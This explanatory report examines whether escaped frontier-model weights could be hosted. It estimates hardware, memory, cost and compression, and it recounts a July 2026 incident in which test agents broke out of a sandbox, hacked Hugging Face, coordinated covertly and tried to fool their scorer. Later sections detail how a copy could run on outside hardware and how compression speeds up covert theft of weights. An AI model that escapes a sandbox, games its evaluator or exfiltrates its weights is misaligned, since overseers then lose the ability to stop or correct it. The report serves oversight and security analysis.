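# Hosting escaped AI model weights: the hardware they need, and whether cloud providers could detect and refuse them

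## What does it mean for model weights to escape, and why does hosting matter?

A large language model is a set of files. Nearly all of the data in them is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Using the trained weights to produce output is called inference. A computer converts text into numbers, uses the weights to calculate the next fragment of text, and repeats the calculation for each fragment after that. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their most capable ("frontier") models on machines they control and sell only the output, so customers can use a model without having a copy of it.

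Inference at this scale runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out many multiplications at once. The weights have to be in memory that the GPUs can reach quickly, and a frontier model usually needs more of it than one GPU has, so operators split the model across several. The standard unit is a node, a server that typically holds eight data-centre GPUs with fast links between them. Some organisations buy nodes, but many rent them from a cloud provider, which owns the servers and supplies the power. The customer opens an account, pays by the hour and controls the rented machine over the internet. Hosting a model means supplying the machines that run it, whether or not the host knows what the machines are running.

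Model weights have escaped once they run, or could run, outside their developer's control. Control here means that the developer can log what the model does, filter requests, retrain the model and stop it. Much of the machinery for this is separate from the weights, so a copied file would not include it. Losing that machinery could change how the model behaves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in tests on hacking tasks, the company's models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, neither of which is part of the weights.

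### Three ways out, and some things that are not escape

An employee or an outside hacker can steal a model's weights by copying the files. A developer can release them by mistake, for instance by publishing the wrong files or leaving a storage account open to the public. The model can also copy itself out if it is an agent, meaning it is connected to tools that let it run commands. To do so, it has to reach the place where its weights are stored and send them somewhere else.

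In all three cases the files leave the developer's control, but the cases differ in who has to get the model running. A state that steals weights may already own a data centre and employ people who can run it. After a mistaken release, anyone who downloaded the files in time can try, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A model that copied itself out has only what it can obtain over a network connection. Controls on commercial hosting therefore restrict the self-copying model most and barely affect a thief who already has GPUs.

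An AI system can also do harm at a distance while its weights stay where the developer put them. Sourbut's October 2026 taxonomy distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Going by the plain meaning of these terms, a system breaks in when it enters computers that belong to someone else, and breaks out when it gets past the barriers its developer set up to confine it. In a full escape, the weights themselves end up running elsewhere. In insider infiltration, the system misuses access that an organisation gave it, so it doesn't have to break through any barrier.

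These can happen separately. The blogger Zvi, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, describes tests in which an Anthropic model hacked into real companies in three cases. Its sandbox, the isolated environment for such tests, had open internet access because of a miscommunication, so the model could reach the companies without escaping the sandbox. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) discuss something close to the insider case. They want government agencies and their contractors to treat the models they deploy as possible insider threats, because a model could use its authorised access to cause damage. Either kind of misconduct could be a step towards full escape, but only full escape raises the question of hosting, because in the other cases the weights are still running on machines that the developer or its customer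 controls.

### The breakout of July 2026

Only one of the rogue AI incidents public by early August 2026 involved an AI breaking out, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. It began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks built on real vulnerabilities, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI ran the models as agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and had switched off the filters that normally block such work.

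In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the incident to 8 July, when agents reached the internet through a flaw in an internal software service. Over the next days, they found login credentials that others had left exposed online. They used these credentials, and further flaws in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to run commands on 41 of the company's production workers, the processes that handle datasets. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a relay. An internal research model comparable in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

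Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, and a colleague from Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were sharing an improvised message board, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some experts object to calling this behaviour "rogue". In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University says that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, in a sandbox with very lax security. This disagreement matters little for hosting, because a copy needs the same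 memory and power regardless of why it is running.

OpenAI was slow to notice that its own agents had hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted it the next day only as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover its agents' role a day later.

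Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, writes that the model "broke its way out" of OpenAI's sandbox and then broke into Hugging Face. No published account describes the weights running anywhere but at OpenAI. The agents put a small control program on Hugging Face's workers that fetched instructions and sent back results. Consistent with this, METR found that activity against Hugging Face dropped on 12 July after a large number of agent runs had ended, including those of every coordinator it had identified. METR does not know why so many ended at once, and it thinks a lack of useful results also played a part. The attack needed OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could end it by stopping its own workloads. By 23 July staff reported that the whole family of internal models had been shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and stopped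 one more saved version that was still in use.

OpenAI has not said whether a copy of the weights left anyway. In an update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) reports that it deactivated and encrypted the internal model and restricted access to it. According to the technical report, OpenAI also moved the saved versions into restricted storage, removed them from their original locations and began to change the keys. These steps protect the copies that OpenAI knows about. METR could not settle the question because it had agreed with OpenAI to leave the extent of the security compromise out of its investigation.

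The essay *…but have the weights left the server?* had asked for this before the August reports appeared. It argues that OpenAI should have to show that no copy is running on someone else's computer, and that every developer should have to do the same whenever an AI gets out of its sandbox. The writer concedes that a hidden copy "doesn't seem all that likely" but thinks this is no excuse. Other safety-critical industries have to document that their failure rates are tiny, but here independent experts have nothing to examine.

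The writer seems to be right about likelihood. OpenAI describes the agents as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym, and a second copy of the weights would not have helped with that. Among the files the agents moved whose sizes the technical report gives, the largest was 731 megabytes, which is tiny compared with a frontier model. However, the agents had been reaching the internet for eleven days when the alert came, and on 19 July they gained administrator rights in an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI has not published how much data left the network or whether those rights extended to the stored weights, information that would largely settle the question.

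### From a copied file to a running model

Suppose a copy had left. It would still have been only a file, with several steps to go before it could do anything.

Copying the weights is a substantial job. The sizes of closed frontier models are not public, but a model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A connection that sustains one gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second would transfer it in 8,000 seconds, about two and a quarter hours. At a tenth of that speed, the transfer would take most of a day. Anyone who measures outbound traffic has a fair chance of noticing this, and OpenAI lists detection by volume among the controls in its response to the July incident. If the developer keeps the weights encrypted, the copier also needs the key. Finding somewhere to store the file is probably the easy part. During the July attack, the agents used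 one outside account to store data and another as a relay and staging post.

The copy then needs hardware with enough available GPU memory in one place. Somebody has to rent that hardware, buy it or take it over from its owner.

The next step is to install the weights, which cannot run on their own. Running them requires code that describes how the model's layers fit together, the table that converts text into numbers, and software that divides the work among the GPUs. All of this is free to download for openly published models. Whoever takes a closed model's weights may also have to take some of the developer's code or reconstruct it.

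A model that copies itself out faces a further difficulty. Until the new copy starts, the original has to do all the work while still running on the developer's machines. It would have to find the hardware and install the copy from there, and if the developer stops it halfway, the file sits unused. The eleven days in July are a worrying indication of how long a model could have to do this, although OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

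Once the copy is running, it needs a network connection and agent software to act on anything. To keep running, it must either keep earning or stealing money to rent a machine, or stay unnoticed on a hijacked one. Rent is charged by the hour, and a customer who stops paying loses the machine. The owner of a hijacked machine pays the bill and may start to question the charges.

### Why attention turns to the hardware

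Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told Gulf News that for a model on outside hardware "there's no one to turn you off", because either the model pays for its own hosting or the people paying do not know it is there. The developer can no longer turn the model off, but whoever owns the hardware can. Hosting is attractive as a control point because the owner can cut the power to a machine without knowing anything about AI, if someone gives them a reason to. Deleting the weights is less reliable, since copying a file costs almost nothing and nobody can be sure of having deleted the last copy.

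John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, goes further in the same article, saying that today's best models "require massive data centers just to run them" and that very little infrastructure in the world could host one. If he is right, there are few places to watch. But running a single copy takes far less hardware than training a model or serving millions of customers, so the requirement may be closer to a few nodes than to a data center. According to a note beneath *…but have the weights left the server?*, anybody with more than 100 gigabytes of GPU memory would probably notice something using it all. That seems plausible for a laboratory with one expensive server, but much less so for a cloud provider, whose customers rent GPUs to use them fully.

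The same distinction applies to a recent warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of the July kind could take over the internet "with a persistent botnet", a lasting network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports the warning, along with experts' doubts about the resources such a botnet would need. If the hijacked computers only carry out orders, as Hugging Face's workers did, the model is still with its developer, who can stop it there. If they have to run the model themselves, the takeover would depend on whether the botnet can capture machines able to hold it.

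### A copy that waits

Escaped weights are hard to control through hardware when they are stored but not running. A terabyte of weights fits on an ordinary hard disk and needs no GPU and almost no power. In a storage account, an encrypted archive looks much like any other backup. If every provider refused to host the model today, the file would still exist in a year, when GPUs may be cheaper or checks less strict. On this view, denying access to hardware only delays someone from running the model.

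The objection is right about files, but weights sitting on a disk compute nothing, so they cannot start themselves. Someone or something else has to load and run them: a person who holds a copy, a simple program left on a cheap server, or another AI agent that comes across the archive. The July incident contains a small precedent for the last of these. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a shared cache. OpenAI reports that they used it to regain administrator access to the service the earlier agents had compromised. Those few credentials and scripts work on any computer, but whoever finds a stored frontier model still has to obtain GPUs to run it.

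## How much hardware does a frontier model need to run?

The amount of hardware depends mainly on memory. Besides the weights, the GPUs need room for the text the model is working on, and a simple formula gives the total:

memory ≈ P × b + k × L × n

P is the number of weights, which engineers usually call parameters, and b is the number of bytes per weight. A trillion weights take up 2,000 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits per weight (b = 2), 1,000 GB at 8 bits (b = 1) and 500 GB at 4 bits (b = 0.5).

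The rest of the formula, k × L × n, is working memory. A model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments that average roughly three-quarters of an English word. For every token in a conversation, it stores intermediate results that it reuses to calculate later tokens, in what engineers call the key-value cache. Here k is the number of bytes the cache takes up per token, L is the length of each conversation in tokens, and n is the number of conversations running at once. The model's design determines k. If k were 100 kilobytes (kB), a conversation of 100,000 tokens would take up 10 GB, and fifty such conversations at once would take up 500 GB.

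An operator who is short of memory can run fewer or shorter conversations. The operator can also shrink the weights by storing each one in fewer bits (quantization), which somewhat reduces output quality.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The seven open models compared in Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* are all mixture-of-experts models. They divide much of the network into smaller networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token, which makes large models faster and cheaper to run than using every weight would. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has about 1.05 trillion weights. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, it has 128 experts and uses four of them at each step, along with one shared expert that is always in use. Between 49 and 52 billion of its weights, depending on the source, are active,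 meaning that they take part in calculating a given token.

The number of active weights determines the model's speed. Each active weight requires roughly two arithmetic operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so Mistral Large 4 does about 100 billion operations per token. If it used all its weights, it would do 2.1 trillion.

A mixture-of-experts model needs little computation for its size, but its design doesn't reduce the memory a server must have. Mistral Large 4 selects experts separately for each token, and any of them may be used next. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) points out that all 1.05 trillion weights therefore have to stay loaded.

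The weights don't have to be in GPU memory. A server with well over a terabyte (TB) of ordinary memory could hold Mistral Large 4 and run it on its main processors, but slowly. The processors would have to read about 49 GB of active weights for each token. At 400 GB a second, a plausible rate for a large server, they could generate at most eight tokens a second in a single conversation. That might be enough for one agent whose work isn't urgent, but it would be far too slow to be useful for a large group.

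### A worked example: Mistral Large 4

Mistral put the weights of Mistral Large 4 online for anyone to download in October 2026, so its requirements are public.

At 8 bits, the formula gives 1,050 GB for the weights, and the published file is slightly larger, at 1,060 GB. A node of eight H200s has 1,128 GB, which leaves 68 GB for working memory and the software that runs the model. At 100 kB per token, even the whole 68 GB would hold only 680,000 tokens, less than one conversation at the model's maximum length of a million. Digital Matters calls this configuration a trap. It cites the guide for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, which lists the 8-bit version as confirmed on H200s only with two nodes, or sixteen GPUs.

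Mistral's own compressed version takes 610 GB, more than the 525 GB that four bits per weight would give, because it stores only the experts in 4 bits and keeps the other layers at 8. The 4-bit format also needs a scaling factor for each small block of weights, which helps bring the average to about 4.6 bits per weight. Eight H100s have 640 GB, so this version fits in theory, but the remaining 30 GB is too little for serious agent work. H100s also lack circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. On these GPUs, the 4-bit version saves memory but runs no faster than the 8-bit one, according to vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide to running the model's predecessor.

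Newer hardware makes this much easier. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral asks for four B200s or B300s to run the compressed version. Four B200s, half a node, have 720 GB of memory, which leaves 110 GB free once the model is loaded. A full node of B300s has 2,100 GB, enough for the 8-bit version with a terabyte to spare. By contrast, Mistral trained the model on 3,800 chips.

Somewhat smaller models fit on old hardware too. Mistral says the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion weights, can run on a single node of A100s, a GPU from 2020.

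The other open models in Tom's Hardware's comparison vary widely in size. The memory figures below are calculated from each model's published number of weights, and the 4-bit column assumes each model compresses as well as Mistral Large 4. The scores are from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

| Model | Total weights | Active weights | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Index score |
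|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 2,800 GB | 1,630 GB | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 1,600 GB | 930 GB | 36 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 1.05 trillion | 49–52 billion | 1,050 GB | 610 GB | 38 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.0 trillion | 42 billion | 1,000 GB | 580 GB | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 750 GB | 440 GB | 45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 550 GB | 320 GB | 39 |
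| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion | 320 GB | 190 GB | 42 |

Larger models in this group don't reliably score higher. GLM-5.3-Flash outscores the preview of Mistral Large 4 despite having less than a third as many weights, and the second-largest model has the lowest score. So a closed model's test results are weak evidence of how much memory it needs.

### How large are the closed models?

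Outsiders have usually estimated the size of closed models from their output speed and price, but this requires guessing the developer's hardware and software, and the estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Two papers from 2026 instead estimate size from what a model has memorised. A weight can store only a few bits of information, so a model that has memorised more obscure facts probably has more weights.

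In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, from common knowledge to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Li tested 93 open models of known size and found that each tenfold increase in the number of weights added about 16 percentage points to the score. This relationship can be used to estimate a closed model's size from its score. For mixture-of-experts models, scores followed the total number of weights more closely than the active number, which is useful here because the total determines how much memory a model needs.

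The estimates are about 5.3 trillion weights for GPT-5.5 Pro, 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 and 1.1 trillion for GPT-5.4. They are very rough. Li's 90% ranges extend about threefold in either direction, which for GPT-5.5 Pro means 1.7 to 17.1 trillion. Only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than one trillion weights, and the larger has 1.6 trillion, so the estimates for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 are extrapolations.

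Small changes in the score also change the size estimate a lot. The score rises by 16 points for each tenfold increase in size, so a model that loses five points by declining questions it could have answered will look about half its real size. This seems to have happened with Anthropic's Opus models. The method gives about 890 billion weights for Claude Opus 4.5 but only 236 billion for Opus 4.8, which refuses far more often. Li does not think the models shrank and treats the estimates for such cautious models as lower bounds.

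Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, measured how well models predict the next word of famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. All large models have presumably seen these texts many times in training, so differences in accuracy should mostly reflect size. The method estimates only a safe minimum size, and when Nikolić tried it on 16 open mixture-of-experts models, none of the minimums exceeded the true size. For closed models, it gives minimums of more than 400 billion weights for the main Google and Anthropic models but only 111 billion for GPT-5.4, a tenth of Li's estimate. The two results are compatible because a model can be much larger than its minimum, but the gap shows how little anyone outside the companies knows about model sizes.

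The table below converts Li's estimates into numbers of nodes, assuming that working memory and software take up a tenth of each node and that the models would compress like Mistral Large 4. The numbers in brackets correspond to the ends of Li's 90% ranges.

| Model | Estimated weights | B200 nodes at 4 bits | B200 nodes at 8 bits | H100 nodes at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 5.3 trillion (1.7–17.1) | 3 (1–8) | 5 (2–14) | 10 (3–30) |
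| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion (1.1–11.2) | 2 (1–6) | 3 (1–9) | 7 (2–20) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion (0.5–5.1) | 1 (1–3) | 2 (1–4) | 3 (1–9) |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (0.3–3.4) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1–3) | 2 (1–6) |

A single copy of one of these models would need between one node and about thirty, and most of the central estimates are five or fewer. Li's estimates don't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may be larger. Even so, a few nodes per copy is far less hardware than the massive data centres Thickstun described. The highest figure in the table is 240 GPUs, a small fraction of what Mistral used for training.

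### One model across several machines

A model that needs more than one node has to be divided between them, and the connection between nodes is much slower than the links inside each one. Within a node, operators usually split every layer of the model across all eight GPUs, which then have to combine their results at each layer, dozens of times per token. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, recommends this method for Mistral Large 3 on a single node. For several nodes, it describes an alternative that places different experts on different GPUs, so the GPUs exchange data only when a token goes to its experts, but this is considerably harder to set up.

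Another arrangement, called pipeline parallelism, suits ordinary networks. The first machine holds the model's first few layers, the next machine holds the layers after those, and so on. For each token, a machine runs its layers and passes on a single list of numbers, whose length is the model's hidden size, typically several thousand.

A participant in an online forum on AI safety estimated how well this would work for a model with 10 trillion weights that uses a quarter of them for each token. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 10 TB. In the example, it runs on twenty nodes of eight H100s each, with 12.8 TB of GPU memory in total and a link between nodes that carries 1 GB a second.

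The network sets the limit on speed. With a hidden size of 32,768 and one byte per number, each token sends about 32 kB to the next node, so the link can carry

10⁹ ÷ 32,768 ≈ 30,000 tokens a second.

Real links rarely run at full capacity, so the estimate assumes half of this, 15,000 tokens a second.

At 15,000 tokens a second, the GPUs would work at 20–25% of their capacity. A quarter of the weights is 2.5 trillion, and each node handles a twentieth of those, or 125 billion. At two operations per weight, a node does 250 billion operations per token, or 3.75 × 10¹⁵ a second. Its eight H100s can do about 16 × 10¹⁵ a second in 8-bit arithmetic.

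This is a respectable result for hardware on a slow connection, though the person who made the estimate called the link borderline and warned that models with a smaller share of active weights would do worse. Current models do have a much smaller share. Mistral Large 3, for example, uses about a sixteenth of its weights for each token. But its hidden size is also smaller than in the forum example, at 7,168 according to Vultr's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, so each token sends less data. The two changes almost cancel out: with both figures, the link carries about 70,000 tokens a second at half capacity and the GPUs work at roughly 27%. However, a model with 10 trillion weights would probably have a larger hidden size than Mistral Large 3. If it were still 32,768, the GPUs would work at about 6%. The copy would still produce 15,000 tokens a second, but it would occupy 160 mostly idle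 GPUs.

The calculation's bigger weakness is that it leaves out the tokens the model reads, which have to cross the network just like the tokens it writes. Agents read a great deal, including web pages, files, and the output of their own commands. If an agent read ten new tokens for each one it wrote, the useful output would fall from 15,000 tokens a second to fewer than 1,400.

Delay is a further problem, because a token has to pass through all twenty nodes before the model can start on the next token of the same conversation. If this takes 50 milliseconds within one data centre, each conversation advances at 20 tokens a second, and the nodes must run 750 conversations at once to reach 15,000 tokens a second. They have 2.8 TB of memory left for these conversations. At 100 kB per token, that is enough for about 37,000 tokens each, which is workable.

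If the nodes were in different cities, with 30 milliseconds of delay between one and the next, a trip would take at least 600 milliseconds, and each conversation would advance at fewer than two tokens a second. Filling the link would take 9,000 conversations at once, which would leave room for only about 3,000 tokens in each, too few for most agent work. An ordinary network inside one building is therefore good enough to run a very large model, but nodes scattered across a continent would make a poor host, even with the same bandwidth.

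### Power, rent and speed

An eight-GPU server with H100s or H200s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, roughly as much as an electric shower, and one with B200s draws about 14. Cooling adds to this. By Li's central estimate, Claude Fable 5 at 8 bits would need three B200 nodes, which would draw about 42 kilowatts. The worst case in the table, thirty H100 nodes, would draw about 300 kilowatts, which a small commercial data centre can supply.

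The output from this power depends heavily on the setup. NVIDIA claims more than 5 million tokens a second per megawatt for Mistral Large 3, with each user receiving 40 tokens a second. That is about a fifth of a joule per token, or 8 watts per user. At the same efficiency, a 14-kilowatt node would generate about 70,000 tokens a second. However, NVIDIA's figure is for a rack of 72 closely linked GPUs, and an operator with a single node should expect less.

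Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens for access to Mistral Large 4 on its own servers. According to Digital Matters, someone who rents an eight-GPU node would have to produce about 17,000 tokens a second around the clock to match that price. This implies that the node rents for about $128 an hour, or $16 per GPU.

### Many conversations on one installation

Operators reach rates like 17,000 tokens a second by batching, which means calculating the next token of many conversations together. No single conversation runs that fast. Much of the time it takes to write a token goes into reading weights from memory, and once the GPU has read a weight, it can use it for every conversation in the batch with little extra time.

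Sharing a node among agents lowers the cost per token. If a single agent generates 40 tokens a second on the $128-an-hour node, a million tokens cost about $890. With 64 agents running at that same speed, the cost falls to $14. Matching the $2.10 that Mistral charges would take about 425 agents.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate this, because different conversations need different experts. With four of 128 experts chosen at random for each token, a batch of 64 conversations would use

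1 − (1 − 4/128)⁶⁴ ≈ 87%

of the experts in a layer, so the GPUs have to read most of the model at every step. Suppose a node can read 60 TB a second from its memory, roughly what eight B300s manage. For one conversation with Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits, it reads 49 GB per token and can write at most 1,200 tokens a second. For 64 conversations it reads about 900 GB per step and can write at most 4,200 tokens a second in total. Beyond that point, extra conversations add hardly any reading, and a batch of 425 could in principle reach 24,000. These are upper limits, since they leave out the time for the arithmetic and for reading the working memory.

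Hosts recommend settings of roughly this size. Spheron's settings for Mistral Large 3 allow 64 simultaneous conversations on eight GPUs, while Mistral suggests up to 128 on two GPUs for Mistral Small 4, which has 119 billion weights.

One installation of an escaped model could therefore run dozens or hundreds of agents from a single set of weights, each with its own task and conversation. Memory limits the number of agents. The smallest setup for Mistral Large 4, four B200s running the 4-bit version, has 110 GB left over, enough for eleven agents with 100,000 tokens each at 100 kB per token. A full node of B300s would have nearly 1,500 GB left over and could hold about 150 such agents. At that rate, a group of about 1,200 agents, the size of the one METR studied in July, would need eight or nine of these nodes, and more if the model were larger than Mistral Large 4. Agents waiting for a command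 to finish don't need the GPU, so an operator could fit in more by moving their working memory elsewhere.

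## How much capability is lost by running a smaller copy?

The less hardware a copy needs, the more places could host it without anyone noticing. An operator can shrink a model by storing its weights in fewer bits, removing parts of it, or training a smaller model to imitate it. The operator can also run the full-size model on cheaper hardware and accept slow output, or abandon the escaped model and run a small open one instead. These options differ greatly in how much capability they sacrifice, and short tests often understate the loss for agents, which have to get many steps right in a row.

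### Fewer bits per weight

Storing a model's weights at 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory they need and seems to reduce capability very little. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six open models as customer-service agents at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and none scored significantly worse at 8 bits than at 16. Mistral publishes Large 4 at 8 bits, so anyone who downloads it already has the smaller version.

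Studies disagree about how much capability models lose at 4 bits. Dong, Tang and colleagues tested 15 models in *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025) and found that 4-bit versions lost only 1–3% on planning workflows and using tools, but 10–15% on real-world applications. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues gave four coding models 115 competition problems in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) and found no statistically significant loss. However, the models solved so few problems that the study could easily have missed a real loss. The largest model solved 13.9% at 16 bits and about 11% at 4 bits, about a fifth fewer.

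Final scores can also hide damage. In one of the two settings Jang and colleagues used, a telephone company's helpdesk, Google's Gemma-4-31B completed 66.7% of its tasks at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, but the share of its commands that called a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The score barely changed because the benchmark allows ten failed commands per task, and the model usually recovered. When the researchers counted only tasks completed with at most two failed commands, the gap between the versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7.

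This happened in only one of the ten combinations of model and setting. Alibaba's Qwen-3.6 models hardly ever called missing tools at either 16 or 4 bits. Jang and colleagues conclude that compression amplifies mistakes a model already makes and adds almost no new ones. If so, the damage compression does to an escaped model would depend on weaknesses that only its developer is likely to have measured.

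Small changes in a test can reverse which version of a model scores higher. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compares how well 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models recover when tools temporarily fail. For the Qwen model, the gap ranged from 50 points in favor of one version to 35 points in favor of the other, depending on the wording of the prompt.

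Long conversations are a clearer weakness. Mistral reports that the 4-bit version of Large 3 performs about as well as the 8-bit version up to 64,000 tokens, and recommends the 8-bit version for longer conversations. Agents often exceed that length. In DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software engineering tasks, the median conversation is 92,000 tokens, and an agent takes about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes per task on average. These figures come from *NariQ* (Kim, 2026), which studied what happens to such work below 4 bits.

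Before Kim's work, the usual 3-bit versions did well on short tasks and badly on long ones. One 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, scored 96.9% on a mathematics competition, against 97.7% for the original. On the longer tasks in DeepSWE, it solved only 63% as many as the original, according to tests by Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models. Most compression methods use short pieces of web text as their guide, but Kim changed the compression to preserve the tokens the model writes when it works as an agent. The table shows the results.

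| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | File size | DeepSWE tasks solved (of 113) | Mathematics competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (original) | 55.6 GB | 44 | 97.7% |
| 3 bits | 10.1 GB | 47 | 98.3% |
| 2.5 bits | 8.4 GB | 46 | 96.5% |
| 2 bits | 6.8 GB | 33 | 86.0% |

(The original file includes parts for processing images that the compressed files leave out.)

The model seems to keep its skill down to 2.5 bits but lose a quarter of its solved tasks at 2 bits. Each version had only one attempt per task, so the test could have missed a loss of a few points at 2.5 bits. Kim also tested only one model and works for the company that released the files. If the method carried over to Mistral Large 4, a 2.5-bit version would take up about 330 GB and just fit on two B200s, but nobody has shown that the method works on a model of that size. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) covers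 76 compressed versions from five model families and reports that the loss at a given number of bits varied widely with the model's size, the compression method and the type of task, so Kim's result may not hold for other models.

### Removing experts and training an imitation

A mixture-of-experts model can be made smaller by removing some of its experts. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, deleted half the experts from two open models and found no detectable loss on the main coding benchmark. Nearly all the loss was in abilities outside coding. Removing half the experts would shrink the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 to a little over 300 GB.

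Deleting experts is a worse trade-off for an escaped model than it looks, because the model may also have to deal with people, money and unfamiliar systems. The method is unreliable too. The best way of choosing which experts to delete from one model did significantly worse on the other, so an operator would have to test each model on the work it was meant to do.

Neither method gets a trillion-weight model onto a home computer. Distillation can produce a model that fits, because it trains a separate, smaller model on the large one's output. In the best-known example, from January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model, which has 671 billion weights, to train versions of smaller Qwen models. The research organisation Epoch AI lists their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Qwen2.5 32B scored 47%, and the version trained on R1's output scored 62%. OpenAI's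 o1, which R1 roughly matched, scored 75%. Distillation therefore closed about half the gap between Qwen2.5 32B and o1, with about a twentieth of R1's weights.

These scores come from exam questions, so they don't measure how much of the large model's ability to work for an hour without supervision a distilled model keeps. The large model must also first run on its full hardware to write the training text. Distillation then produces a different model, so it wouldn't help an AI that copied itself out to keep its own weights running, and the smaller model might not pursue the same aims.

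### Full size, but slow

An operator who can wait doesn't have to give up any quality. The same weights produce the same output whether they are in GPU memory, in ordinary memory or on a disk, but reading them from ordinary memory or a disk takes longer.

A server with enough ordinary memory could run Mistral Large 4 at up to eight tokens a second, by the estimate in the previous section. Suppose an agent does a task of DeepSWE's size, with 150 tool calls, and writes 300 tokens for each. That makes 45,000 tokens, which would take

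45,000 ÷ 8 ≈ 5,600 seconds,

or a little over an hour and a half. The server also has to process what the agent reads. At 100 billion operations per token, 92,000 tokens require about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations, or half an hour for processors that manage 5 trillion a second. The whole task would take about two hours if everything ran at full speed, and perhaps twice that in practice.

A solid-state disk is much slower. At 7 GB a second, reading 49 GB of active weights takes seven seconds per token, and the same task would take more than three and a half days. Keeping the most frequently used weights in memory would help, but not enough for work that needs quick responses.

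A model can run from ordinary memory without GPUs. Companies already use servers with a terabyte or more of memory for large databases, so controls that cover only GPUs would miss some possible hosts. But running this way is slow, which is a handicap when someone is trying to stop the model. If a system administrator can investigate and close an account within an hour, an agent that needs two hours for a task may never finish it.

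### A small file to move, a large model to run

A thief can shrink a model much further for transport than for use, because the file doesn't have to work until it arrives. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied a thief who has already reached the weights but can send out only a limited amount of data each day without standing out from normal traffic. In simplified form, their model is

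T = M × c / R

where T is the number of days the theft takes, M is the size of the weights, c is the fraction that remains after compression, and R is the amount of data the thief can send per day. If the developer has a probability p of noticing on any given day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

The researchers assume a model with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits, or 3,600 GB, which compresses to one thirty-second of that size, about 113 GB. They also assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. At the upper end of their assumptions, R is 600 megabytes a day for a service that produces only text. The full file would take 6,000 days to steal, with a 0.2% chance of success, while the compressed file would take 188 days, with an 83% chance. If the service also produces images, R rises to about 31 GB a day, and compression shortens the theft from 118 days to less than four.

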